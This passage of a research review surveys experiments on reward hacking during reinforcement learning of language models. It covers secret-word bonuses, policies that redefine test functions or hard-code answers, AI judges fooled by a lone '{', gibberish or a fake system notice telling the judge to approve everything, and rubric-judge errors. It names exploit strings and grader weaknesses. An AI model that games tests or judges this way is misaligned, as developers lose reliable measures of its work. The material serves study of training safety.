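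Prime Intellect's experiment with six words shows that a starting frequency of a fraction of a percent gives little protection against an exploit as simple as using a single word. Such an exploit is unusually easy to learn because it takes one decision and never fails. Six words cannot support Prime Intellect's broader conclusion that there is no rarity floor, meaning no starting frequency so low that an exploit is safe from being learned. A run of 100 steps with 128 responses each samples 12,800 stories, so a word with a starting probability of one in a million would have only about a 1.3 percent chance of appearing.

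### Competition from the honest task

For its other experiments, the company used a prompt with nine rules. For example, the model had to write about the benefits of exercise in exactly five sentences, without commas and entirely in lower case. The secret word was "silver". Changing how many rules counted, and how they combined into the visible score, changed how fast the word spread.

| Visible score | Its course during training | Steps until half the responses contained "silver" |
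|---|---|---|
| All checks must pass | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all nine checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

"Silver" spread fastest when the visible score was out of reach, a little more slowly when it was perfect from the start, and most slowly when the model could gradually improve it. The company's explanation is that each training step carries a limited amount of learning signal, and the honest task uses up that signal while the model can still get better at the task.

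GRPO's normalization would produce this effect directly. Suppose one response in a group of eight contains "silver" and the secret part carries 30 percent of the reward. If all eight have the same visible score, the response with "silver" gets an advantage of about 2.5, whatever the secret part's weight. If the visible scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, that variation increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, and the word contributes only about 1.5 to the advantage. By this reasoning, the honest task slows learning of the exploit when the task's scores differ within a group, whether or not their average is rising.

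The table gives only one figure per configuration, so small gaps between figures mean little. When Deng and colleagues split ten runs of the same recipe into halves, the median onsets of the halves differed by about 27 percent on average, excluding one recipe that showed no difference. If the word experiment was similarly noisy, the gap between 47 and 58 steps could easily be chance, but the gap between 38 and 77 is less likely to be.

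In one variant, the company added a rule that no word could contain the letter "v", which made "silver" a violation. The model then learned the exploit more readily. According to the company, the rule held down the visible score because so many ordinary words contain a "v", and once that score stopped rising, using the secret word was the main way left to raise the reward. The penalty was also small. If the ten checks counted equally, writing "silver" lost at most a tenth of the visible score, so it still raised the total reward whenever $w$ was above 1/11, or about 9 percent.

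Instructions against the exploit also backfired. With no added instruction, "silver" took off at step 64. It took off at step 51 when the prompt allowed the model to optimize for any scoring patterns, and at step 41 when the prompt told it not to write about metals or metallic colours. In a model with 3 billion parameters, "silver" again took off earliest with the prohibition, at step 53. It took off at step 66 with no instruction and had not taken off by step 100 with permission. The company suspects that mentioning metals makes "silver" more likely and that small models handle "do not" poorly. If so, this is another effect of starting frequency. Counting how often the model produces "silver" under each prompt before training would test this.

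The company also tracked how much the secret reward varied within groups. The variance peaked within two steps of take-off, when 34 to 58 percent of responses contained "silver". This timing is largely arithmetic, though the company takes it as evidence of the mechanism. The variance of a yes-or-no reward is always highest when half the responses earn it, and the company defines take-off as the point where the share of responses containing the word passes one half and stays there. The peak therefore gives no advance warning of take-off, although the rise in variance before it could.

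### Exploits that add to honest work and exploits that replace it

The word "silver" spread faster when the model had already mastered the visible task, because using it earned extra reward on top of the reward for a perfect response. Most coding exploits offer no such bonus, so a model that already solves the problem gains nothing by tampering with the tests.

*When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026) studies an exploit that replaces honest work. It covers the same rebound effect as *From Rebound to Remedy*, in which easier problems kept Phi-4-mini-instruct honest throughout training. An easy task can thus speed up learning of an exploit that adds to the honest reward and prevent learning of one that replaces honest work, while an impossible task favours both kinds.

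An exploit that adds to the reward can also spread because it happens to appear in good answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen3-4B on answers scored by an AI judge, and secretly added a bonus of 0.5 for a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise of the answer itself. Over the first 60 steps, before any exploiting began, the researchers measured whether good answers contained the feature more often than poor ones. They expressed this as an odds ratio, which is above 1 when the feature is more common in good answers.

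Features with higher odds ratios tended to take off earlier in training. On instruction-following tasks, particular words had a ratio of 1.09 and took off at step 116, a required format had a ratio of 0.86 and took off at step 301, and self-praise had a ratio of 0.53 and took off at step 478. On medical questions, onset ranged from step 68 at a ratio of 1.02 to step 460 at a ratio of 0.57. This is likely because training on good answers also reinforces whatever comes with them. However, the comparison has only six runs, and the features' starting frequencies also differed. Two other combinations of feature and task never took off, which the researchers attribute to rarity.

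The model's ability to produce a feature mattered more once the exploit had begun to spread. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it produced the required format 66 percent of the time and each of the others at least 95 percent of the time. In the 100 steps after onset, the frequency of every feature except the format rose by at least 40 percent.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* describes in general terms how learning the honest task affects an exploit. Its equation for the exploit's share of accepted responses has two terms. The first is never negative and grows with that share, so an exploit tends to reinforce itself. The second represents the effect of honest learning. If the changes that make correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones also make exploits more likely relative to correct answers, honest learning speeds up the exploit. If those changes make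 exploits less likely relative to correct answers, honest learning can slow the exploit's growth or reverse it.

### Changing the whole training recipe

Deng and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems of medium and high difficulty. In 305 of their 325 runs, the loophole let the model replace the tests. The prompt said that `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution but did not show the function. If the model defined its own `run_tests()`, that version graded the solution. In the other 20 runs, the model could pass by hard-coding the examples in the prompt. That prompt also asked for the most minimalist code possible, which may have encouraged hard-coding.

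Onset here is the step at which half of all rollouts contain the exploit, counting failed attempts to rig the tests.

They define a *recipe* as the starting model, the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem. Their usual recipe used 16 problems per step with 16 rollouts each. Raising the number of rollouts per problem to 32 or 64 could make onset earlier. They suggest that more rollouts give a rare exploit more chances to appear. The number of problems per step stayed the same, so the total number of rollouts per step also rose, from 256 to 512 or 1,024. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of more rollouts per problem from the effect of a larger total.

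The learning rate had a large effect. Most recipes used $7 \times 10^{-5}$. At $3 \times 10^{-5}$, the real runs showed no variation in recorded onset, probably because none reached the halfway mark before training ended.

Changing the order of the same problems moved onset substantially. Starting with the easiest problems, a common practice, led to earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues think this is because hard problems are then concentrated late in training, when few correct solutions are available to compete with the exploit. The results with Phi-4-mini-instruct do not contradict this, because its training set left out the hardest problems altogether, while an easy-first order only postpones them.

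The team also designed different orders for the same problems by hand and used a simulator to choose the four most promising. In real training, these orders roughly doubled the honest period, delaying the point at which exploits took over by an average of 96.6 percent compared with four simpler orders, including a random one. Before onset, the models also produced correct, honest code slightly more often, by 4.7 percent in relative terms.

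### Predicting onset with a simulator

The simulator, SimHack, represents each problem by the probabilities that the model solves it, exploits the loophole, or does neither. It estimates the starting probabilities from samples collected before training (1,024 per problem for the test-replacement loophole). At each simulated step, it randomly draws rollouts for the scheduled problems, assigns rewards, and normalizes the rewards within each group, much as GRPO does.

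It then updates the log-odds of correct and exploiting responses on every problem, including those outside the current batch. If $\Delta_t$ is the change accumulated by step $t$, the basic update is

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1 + \eta A_t)\,\Delta_t + \eta\, b_t,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The term $b_t$ adds a direct push, and $A_t$ strengthens or weakens changes that have already occurred. Both depend on which problems in the batch produced rewarded solutions or exploits. The full version also carries some momentum from one step to the next. Repeating the simulation with fresh random rollouts gives a distribution of onsets.

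Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model with one random problem order, then used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes with the larger model. The average error was 11.3 percent, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ordering. For comparison, they also used five real runs of each recipe to predict the median of five others, which gave an average error of 23.5 percent and a rank correlation of 0.67.

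Both methods had an error of exactly zero on the recipe with the low learning rate. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9 percent for the simulator and 26.9 percent for the real runs. The simulator was hardly better than the real runs at predicting early onsets, which matter most to someone trying to stop training in time. On a measure of error for the earliest fifth of runs, it scored 0.079 and the real runs scored 0.083. The simulator's main advantage is that it needs less compute. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, less than three runs of the larger model, and the simulations themselves took almost no compute.

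### How exploiting spreads between problems

Starting frequencies, even for each problem separately, would not be enough to make these predictions, because success with an exploit on one problem makes the exploit more likely on others. Deng and colleagues ranked the problems by the simulator's estimate of this effect. The highest-ranked problem in the hard-coding environment was to count the ways to colour a grid. The example exploit returned the expected answers for three inputs and zero for all others.

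In the same environment, rollouts that passed only the visible examples were at first relatively often honest attempts with bugs and much more rarely clear hard-coding, yet hard-coding eventually dominated. The two-behaviour model cannot explain this. Both kinds of rollout earned full marks, so under that model the more common one should have kept its lead. A plausible explanation is that hard-coding works in much the same way on every problem, so each success reinforces it everywhere, while a bug that happens to earn full marks helps only on the problem where it occurred.

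The estimated influence of each problem comes from a model fitted to observed runs. A more direct test would be to remove the problems with the highest estimated influence, repeat the training and see whether the exploit appears later.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The word experiment changed the exploit's starting frequency and kept the recipe fixed. The eight recipes in SimHack's main test all began with the same 4-billion-parameter model, so the starting frequency was the same for all of them and could not explain any difference in onset. The two results are compatible because onset can depend on both the starting frequency and the recipe.

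Under the $1/p_0$ law, making an exploit 2.3 times rarer makes the wait 2.3 times longer. The wait is also inversely proportional to the learning rate, so lowering that rate from $7 \times 10^{-5}$ to $3 \times 10^{-5}$ should have the same effect. A recipe with a more common exploit can therefore have a later onset if its learning rate is lower.

A starting frequency that counts failed attempts can also mislead. In Wu and Tang's runs, many rollouts rewrote the test function from the first step, but most of these attempts failed because the models wrote real checks that their own solutions could not pass. After about ten steps, the models switched to solving the problems honestly but seldom succeeded on the harder ones. From about step 25, they rewrote the tests again, this time with print statements that could not fail, and this version became dominant. The pattern held for both models across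 five random seeds. Because the early rewrites were seldom accepted, their high frequency did not lead to immediate exploitation.

Results from very different tasks look more alike when the exploit's starting frequency is counted per training step rather than per rollout. *Steering RL Training* used a test-replacement task and settings nearly identical to those of Deng and colleagues. Before training, Qwen3-4B exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09 percent of rollouts, or about 0.23 times per step at 256 rollouts per step. It discovered the loophole after roughly 80 to 100 steps. The word "Tuesday" started at 0.2 per step and took just over 100 steps to learn. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the models, learning rates and definitions of onset differed.

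### Counting the groups that contain a success

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, combined starting frequency, group size and training length into one number. They studied a rewarded action whose rarity they could control exactly, rather than an exploit. Small language models, trained from scratch on simple puzzles, had to open a locked chest. A key usually worked, but some locks had changed and needed a hammer instead. After two failures with the key, switching to the hammer was the better choice, and the researchers varied how often the training games showed that switch.

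Before reinforcement learning, the researchers calculated how many groups of attempts in the run should include at least one attempt that switched to the hammer and won. Across 400 runs, the model had an even chance of learning to switch when about 35 such groups were expected, a one in ten chance when about 10 were expected, and a nine in ten chance when about 80 were expected. Other learning rates, optimizers and model sizes changed the number of groups needed, but the expected number still predicted in which runs the model learned to switch.

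The count explains why larger groups can help in one experiment and hurt in another. With 102,400 attempts in total, nine of ten runs learned to switch when the attempts came in groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten did with groups of 256. A second success in the same group adds little, so dividing a fixed number of attempts into larger groups leaves fewer groups to learn from. Deng and colleagues increased the group size without reducing the number of groups, which made each group more likely to contain an exploit. Onset came earlier in their experiment, as the count would predict.

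Repeating the same problems also helped. The model learned to switch in one of ten runs when it saw 400 problems once each, and in all ten when it saw each of them eight times. Each repetition formed a new group and gave the model another chance to succeed. Training runs often go through their problems several times, so an exploit missed on the first pass may appear on a later one.

The puzzles also provide direct evidence that learning spreads between problems. In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch tools for none of the nine pairs of obstacles and tools. It learned to switch for all nine in 53 runs, and for only some of them in the other 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. A model can therefore learn a behaviour on a problem much sooner than its starting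 frequency on that problem alone would suggest.

When the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the training games, none of 90 runs learned it. Training cut the switch's small starting probability by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards. But with four or eight times as much training at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, almost exactly the 15.1 predicted from the count. For a switch ten times rarer, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues estimate that half of the runs would succeed with about 40 times the original training.

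## Experiments with flawed AI judges

AI judges have loopholes that nobody planned, unlike the word and test-replacement experiments, where researchers built the loopholes in. For example, several judges will often mark a maths answer correct when it consists of a single opening bracket. Lyu and colleagues used such judges to test whether starting probability and acceptance rate, both measured before training, predict which loophole a policy will exploit first.

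### Why a model does the grading

The usual grader for mathematics is a program that compares the final answer with a reference answer by fixed rules. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three such programs on answers from a strong reasoning model. The answers that the programs accepted were almost always correct, but the simplest program rejected about 14 percent of correct answers. A program may, for example, reject 45° when the reference is π/4. On general science questions, all three programs rejected more than 40 percent of correct answers.

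Huang and colleagues had a language model re-examine the answers that the grading program rejected, since a model can recognize that 45° and π/4 are the same angle. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with this combined grader averaged 57.3 percent on maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0 percent for one trained with the program alone. For open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice, no program can check the answer, so a model often does all the grading.

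The policy writes the text that the judge reads, so it can influence the verdict without solving the problem. Huang and colleagues wrote 13 types of worthless answer, including single symbols, gibberish and bare claims to be correct, and submitted them to AI judges for 471 maths problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 30 percent of the single symbols and 62 percent of the answers that claimed to be correct and gave a sham explanation. Larger judges usually did better, but Qwen2.5-Math-72B still accepted 38 percent of the sham explanations.

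Judges that reason in writing before reaching a verdict were much easier to fool than xVerify, a pair of small models that output only the verdict. The xVerify models accepted at most about 1 percent of the misleading answers in any of the main categories. Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer can steer a judge's written reasoning, which xVerify doesn't produce. But xVerify was also trained differently from the other judges, so the output format may not fully explain the difference.

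How often a judge accepted nonsense answers in tests did not predict which judge a policy would exploit. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on about 20,000 examples of good grading, which made it more accurate on ordinary answers. After about 450 training steps, the policy began to exploit the fine-tuned judge by submitting "{" or long stretches of gibberish. The policy's training reward surged, while GPT-4o's grades for its answers eventually fell steeply. The policy never exploited the original judge, although that judge accepted 24 percent of lone symbols and 21 percent of gibberish in the tests. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was not strong enough to exploit the original judge's flaws, but this seems implausible because the exploit can be as simple as submitting one bracket.

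### Separating starting probability from acceptance rate

Lyu and colleagues added a fourteenth type of worthless answer to the 13, an opening such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it. They represented each type with one fixed string, except for gibberish, which they generated afresh for each problem. The strings included "{", "True", the French for "it is correct" and a fake system notice telling the judge to approve everything. A string's acceptance rate was the share of 471 maths problems on which a judge marked it correct.

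The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote such answers on its own, so the team fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct solutions after replacing some of them with the strings. They trained three versions of the policy, rotating the doses so that each string made up 0.3 percent of the examples for one version, 1.2 percent for another and 4.0 percent for the third. This let them vary how often the policy wrote a string such as "{" between runs with the same judge, while the judge's acceptance rate for that string stayed the same. Before reinforcement learning, the team drew 4,000 samples from each version on each set of problems to measure how often it wrote each string.

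The 36 main experiments used seven judges. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and a rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, recorded whether each answer was correct. Half of the core experiments used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and the other half used easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times.

The policy learned an exploit in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is starting probability multiplied by acceptance rate. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only six of the runs and the highest starting probability in only two. In five runs it had neither, so only exposure identified it.

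Acceptance rate alone was better at separating dangerous patterns from harmless ones than at distinguishing among the dangerous ones. In random pairs of one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the 24 core runs, the exploited pattern had the higher exposure 97 percent of the time, the higher acceptance rate 94 percent and the higher starting probability 85 percent. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers predicted exploitation worse than chance.

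The 12 out of 12 result comes from fewer than 12 independent tests, because the runs started from only three fine-tuned policies. The team therefore ran six more experiments, each from its own fine-tuned policy.

### When the two measurements disagree

In each of these six runs, the team seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the fine-tuning examples. The policy wrote one pattern more often, and the judge accepted the other more readily.

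One run used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct as the judge. In 2.13 percent of its answers, the policy claimed that its "advanced algorithms" had shown the answer to be correct, and the judge accepted this claim on 61 percent of problems. With 256 rollouts per step, the expected number of rewarded examples was

$$256 \times 0.0213 \times 0.61 \approx 3.3.$$

The competing pattern was a sham explanation that appealed to unnamed theorems. The judge accepted it on 90 percent of problems, but it made up only 0.59 percent of the policy's answers, which gave it an exposure of about 1.4. The policy exploited the claim about algorithms first.

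The table shows the first of the two runs for each pair of patterns.

| Judge | Pattern | Starting probability | Acceptance rate | Exposure per step | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | "Advanced algorithms" | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | step 60 |
| | Sham explanation | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | none |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | step 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | step 50 |
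| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Sham explanation | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | step 60 |
| | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | none |

In all six runs, the policy first learned the pattern with the higher exposure. Acceptance rate alone would have predicted the wrong order in four of them, and starting probability alone in the other two. Because the six policies were fine-tuned separately, this is better evidence that exposure predicts the order than the larger count from the main runs.

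Exposure predicted the timing less precisely. The team predicted the later onsets from the inverse relationship between exposure and onset in the main runs. For the "advanced algorithms" claim, the predicted onset was step 82, with a 90 percent range of 44 to 153, and the actual onset was step 60. All six onsets fell within their ranges, but the top of each range was more than three times the bottom, and all six came earlier than the central prediction. The exploits also gathered rewards faster than most exploits in the main runs. They may have grown faster because they had one seeded competitor instead of thirteen.

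In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 per step took off, which amounts to 576 rewarded examples over 300 steps. By contrast, the small models Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained had a 50% chance of learning to switch tools when about 35 groups were expected to contain a success. Differences in model size, task and learning rate could contribute to this gap, so neither figure is a general threshold.

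### Blocking one exploit

If exposure determines which exploit appears first, blocking that exploit should make the next one appear earlier. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the main runs with a rule that always rejected one pattern. They chose cases in which exposure and acceptance rate gave different predictions, and recorded both predictions before training.

In two runs, blocking the pattern with the highest acceptance rate did not change which pattern the policy exploited. When the exploit that had appeared first against the judge fine-tuned by Huang and colleagues was blocked, the policy moved to the pattern with the next-highest exposure, as predicted. Across the four runs, exposure failed to predict the policy's choice only in the fourth, while acceptance rate failed every time.

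In that fourth run, the fake system notice had the highest exposure of the remaining patterns. The judge accepted it on 30 percent of problems, only slightly more than the 26 percent of the starting policy's answers it accepted overall. The formula for the average normalized advantage gives the notice a gain of only about 0.09 per attempt, compared with about 0.80 for the "advanced algorithms" claim, which the judge accepted 61 percent of the time. The notice stayed rare and the claim took over. However, a sham explanation had slightly higher exposure than the claim and a higher acceptance rate, and it did not spread. Correcting exposure for the average score would therefore have ruled out the notice but still not identified the pattern that took over.

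Blocking the leading exploit delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. If several patterns have similar exposures, removing one gives little protection.

### Only hard problems led to exploitation

The 24 core runs form 12 pairs that differ only in whether the problems were hard or easy. In seven pairs, the policy learned an exploit on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. On easy problems, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 stayed rare.

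The judges accepted about 14.7 percent of the worthless answers to both hard and easy problems, so they were no easier to fool on hard ones. However, the other answers in the group scored lower on hard problems. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted 19 to 23 percent of all answers to hard problems and 61 to 67 percent of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

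Rejected attempts widen the difference further, because they penalize an exploit more when most other answers earn reward. Exposure adjusted for the average score separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than exposure alone, at 99 percent versus 97 percent, mainly because the adjustment lowered the ranking of patterns that had stayed rare on easy problems.

These results match the theory's prediction for unreliable exploits, but they do not fully isolate the effect of difficulty, because the easy and hard problems also came from two datasets in different proportions.

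### The first exploit may not last

Exposure predicts which exploit appears first, but a different one may dominate by the end of training. In three of the four two-pattern runs where the less common pattern had the higher acceptance rate, that pattern replaced the first exploit. Its onset in those runs came 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first exploit's.

A later exploit can take over only if it scores above the average, which the first exploit has already raised. In all six runs with a second onset, including two main runs and one with a blocked pattern, the later exploit had a higher acceptance rate than the first.

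An exploit with a higher acceptance rate can still fail to take over. Both runs that paired the "advanced algorithms" claim with the sham explanation used the same judge. In one, the explanation started at 0.39 percent of answers and rose sharply 20 steps after the claim did. In the other, it started higher, at 0.59 percent, but disappeared from the policy's answers before its higher acceptance rate could make it spread. Chance can determine which exploit a model ends up with, even when the first exploit it learns is predictable.

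### Without seeding, nothing happened

Lyu and colleagues also trained three policies that had gone through the same fine-tuning without any planted strings. Even with hard problems and the judge that was easiest to fool, none of them learned an exploit within 300 steps, while all three matching runs with planted strings did.

The original policy rarely wrote answers in the 14 families. Even if the judge had accepted every one, their combined exposure would have been about 0.03 per step, roughly 70 times lower than that of any pattern that came first in the main runs. If the relationship between exposure and onset held at that level, the first exploit would appear after more than 10,000 steps. This estimate is rough because it lies far outside the range the team measured.

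Huang and colleagues' policy did find the bracket exploit without any seeding, but it had many more chances. Each training step used 8,192 rollouts, so by step 450 it had produced about 3.7 million, 48 times as many as a full run by Lyu and colleagues. The model was also larger and had not been trained to follow instructions, so it may have written stray symbols more often. The three unseeded runs showed no exploitation, but this is weak evidence that a longer or larger run would be safe.

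Because the exploits were seeded, the experiments show which one becomes most common among patterns that the policy already produces at a measurable rate, as it might after fine-tuning on contaminated data. They don't show how a policy first comes to write such answers. Every run used 256 rollouts per step, so the experiments also don't show whether the number of rewarded examples per step matters more than their share of all rollouts. This distinction is important when applying the results to training runs with much larger batches.

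The direct test of dose was also inconclusive. In the core runs, none of the 112 cases with a string seeded at 0.3 percent led to exploitation, compared with two of 112 at 1.2 percent and seven of 112 at 4.0 percent. Exploitation rose with dose, as expected, but the p-value of 0.056 narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The test had little power because all nine exploits belonged to four of the 14 families.

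### Why a policy exploited the more accurate judge

Exposure also better explains the puzzling result of Huang and colleagues. They averaged acceptance rates over many versions of each worthless answer, and on lone symbols their two judges looked similar, at 24 percent for the original and 30 percent for the fine-tuned one. Lyu and colleagues measured individual strings and found that the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63 percent of problems, while the original accepted it on 13 percent. For "Thought process:", the rates were 61 and 37 percent. Because a policy learns to write particular strings, an average over many versions can hide a string that the policy could exploit.

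Lyu and colleagues then trained the same three seeded policies against both judges on hard problems. The policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs but the original judge in only one, which was also the only run where the original judge's highest exposure passed 1.92. Each pair of runs started from the same policy, so differences in ability cannot explain the result. The original judge also had exploitable flaws, but its acceptance rates for the strings the policies wrote were usually too low for the policies to learn to exploit them.

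Fine-tuning a judge on ordinary answers can therefore make it both more accurate and easier to exploit. Newer judges are not always safer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted "{" on 85 percent of problems, but none of the other 13 strings on more than about 3 percent. Lyu and colleagues also tested Qwen3.8-27B, also from 2026, which accepted no string on more than 1.5 percent of problems. They did not train a policy against it because even the largest exposure would have been below 0.17 per step. Their xVerify runs produced no exploits, and Huang and colleagues also found none when they trained an unseeded policy with a larger xVerify model.

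### Planted preferences in a rubric judge

Open-ended questions have no reference answer, so developers often give the judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria such as "lists at least three symptoms". The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. A judge may also favour features unrelated to the rubric, such as a flattering tone. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* imitates such preferences with secret bonuses. In its test environment, CHERRL, one copy of Qwen3.5-27B scores the answer's quality and another awards the bonus.

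The researchers planted four preferences in each of two tasks (following instructions and answering medical questions). They considered an exploit to have begun once the bonus was inflating the average reward and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. The table gives the onset step for each run.

| Planted preference | Following instructions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
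| Polite or reassuring closing | none | 68 |
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Three-part structure | 301 | none |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

On medical questions, the exploits that the policy learned early were close to what a chatbot would write anyway. The rewarded words came from closing phrases such as "feel free to ask", so they overlapped with the polite closings rewarded in another run. The policy learned self-praise late in both tasks. In those runs, it learned to end by commenting on how well its answer met the user's needs, which is an odd thing to add to medical advice.

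The researchers attribute the order in which the features were learned mainly to how strongly each was associated with good answers early in training. But the judge rewarded these features whenever it detected them, so how often each was rewarded depended mostly on how often it appeared at the start. Those differences in starting frequency could explain much of the order even without any association with good answers.

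Further runs with bonuses of different sizes weaken the researchers' explanation. They conclude that features less associated with good answers took longer to discover at every bonus size. But at bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the three-part structure was more strongly associated with good answers than the medical closing phrases were, and its onset was still much later. At a bonus of 0.3, the structure had an odds ratio of 0.88 and an onset at step 316, compared with 0.79 and step 133 for the closing phrases. This comparison mixes two tasks, but so does the original ranking of six runs.

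Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset of the closing phrases from step 133 to step 70, but moved the onset of the three-part structure only from step 316 to step 262. The structure's frequency also took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 percent, whatever the size of the bonus, while the closing phrases went from 20 to 60 percent in fewer than 30 steps. The researchers attribute the structure's slow growth to Qwen3-4B's trouble producing it on request.

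### Unplanned errors in rubric grading

Rubric judges also make mistakes that nobody planted. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models served as a reference panel. Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and counted how many the whole panel rejected.

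| Training judge | Task | Wrong share of new credit, first checkpoint | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 39% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 15–21% | no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28% | no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. Larger policies had the same problem. In medical runs with 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter policies, the wrong share also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

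The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36 percent of cases, the judge gave full credit for meeting only part of a criterion, such as naming two items when the rubric required three. In 35 percent, it credited something the answer only implied. In the remaining 29 percent, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific point. These proportions barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as the other judge.

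In the bracket experiments, one exploit usually crowded out the others because they competed for the same rollouts. A response that consists only of "{" cannot also be a fake system notice. An answer graded with a rubric can benefit from dozens of grading mistakes at once, so one exploit need not displace another. These mistakes were also common from the start, so the policy was rewarded for them early in training. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10 percent of medical criteria and 20 percent of science criteria in answers from the untrained policy.

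### When the rubric is the loophole

Even a perfect judge would not remove every exploit, because the rubric itself may be incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues found that about 90 percent of the weight in their medical rubrics was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9 percent was for accuracy or the absence of unwanted content.

Even with the stronger training judge, the medical policy's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 over training. The reference panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 86 percent of prompts when it graded with the rubric, but the same models preferred the starting model's answers on 78 percent when they judged overall quality without it. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

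Safety disclaimers gained the most. The policy met 26 percent of the disclaimer criteria before training and 60 percent afterwards, while its success rate on specific facts rose only from 21 to 34 percent. Training reinforces disclaimers far more often because advice to consult a doctor can earn credit on many medical questions, while a particular fact usually helps on only one. Hard-coding is reinforced often in programming tasks for the same reason. The analysis is correlational, and the team did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would have prevented the change.

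In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) partially test whether repeated criteria encourage exploitation. Many of their rubrics contained generic criteria such as "well-organized", which a policy can satisfy on every prompt by opening with a bulleted summary. In their ordinary medical run with an 8-billion-parameter policy, a stronger judge's score peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising. They then removed a random subset of each rubric's criteria at every training step, using the same subset for all rollouts in a group.

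Removing about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600 from 28.2 to 30.1 percent on the medical benchmark and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent on the science benchmark. The best scores reached during training changed much less, so the removal mainly slowed the later decline. Removing similarly worded criteria together worked even better, probably because a near-duplicate could otherwise keep rewarding the same shortcut.

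The growth laws for exploits do not predict this benefit. On average, random removal reduces the effect of every criterion equally, and GRPO's normalization cancels that scaling. Only noise remains, and it is greatest for answers whose advantage comes from a single criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow shortcuts more than it slows broad improvement, but they present the idea as an intuition and ran each condition only once. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the rollouts in a group instead lowered the stronger judge's medical score to 27.0 percent, below that of the ordinary run, possibly because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

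## Experiments that change what the model has seen before reinforcement learning

The experiments with AI judges set an exploit's starting probability by planting worthless answers in the fine-tuning data. In ordinary development, that probability comes from a model's pretraining text, the examples it was trained to imitate and the instructions in its prompt. Several experiments have varied these sources to see which exploits a model then learns.

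### A small share of cheating examples

Khalifa and colleagues used an arithmetic puzzle made up of two files. One file holds the given numbers, the target and an empty slot for an expression. The other holds a function that checks whether the expression uses every number once and reaches the target. The model has to write out both files in full, and it earns the proxy reward if its own version of the check passes. The true reward tests the expression against the original numbers and target. A simple program can compute both rewards, so the researchers could measure cheating exactly.

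The eight models were Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat under reinforcement learning alone. The other six got better at the arithmetic.

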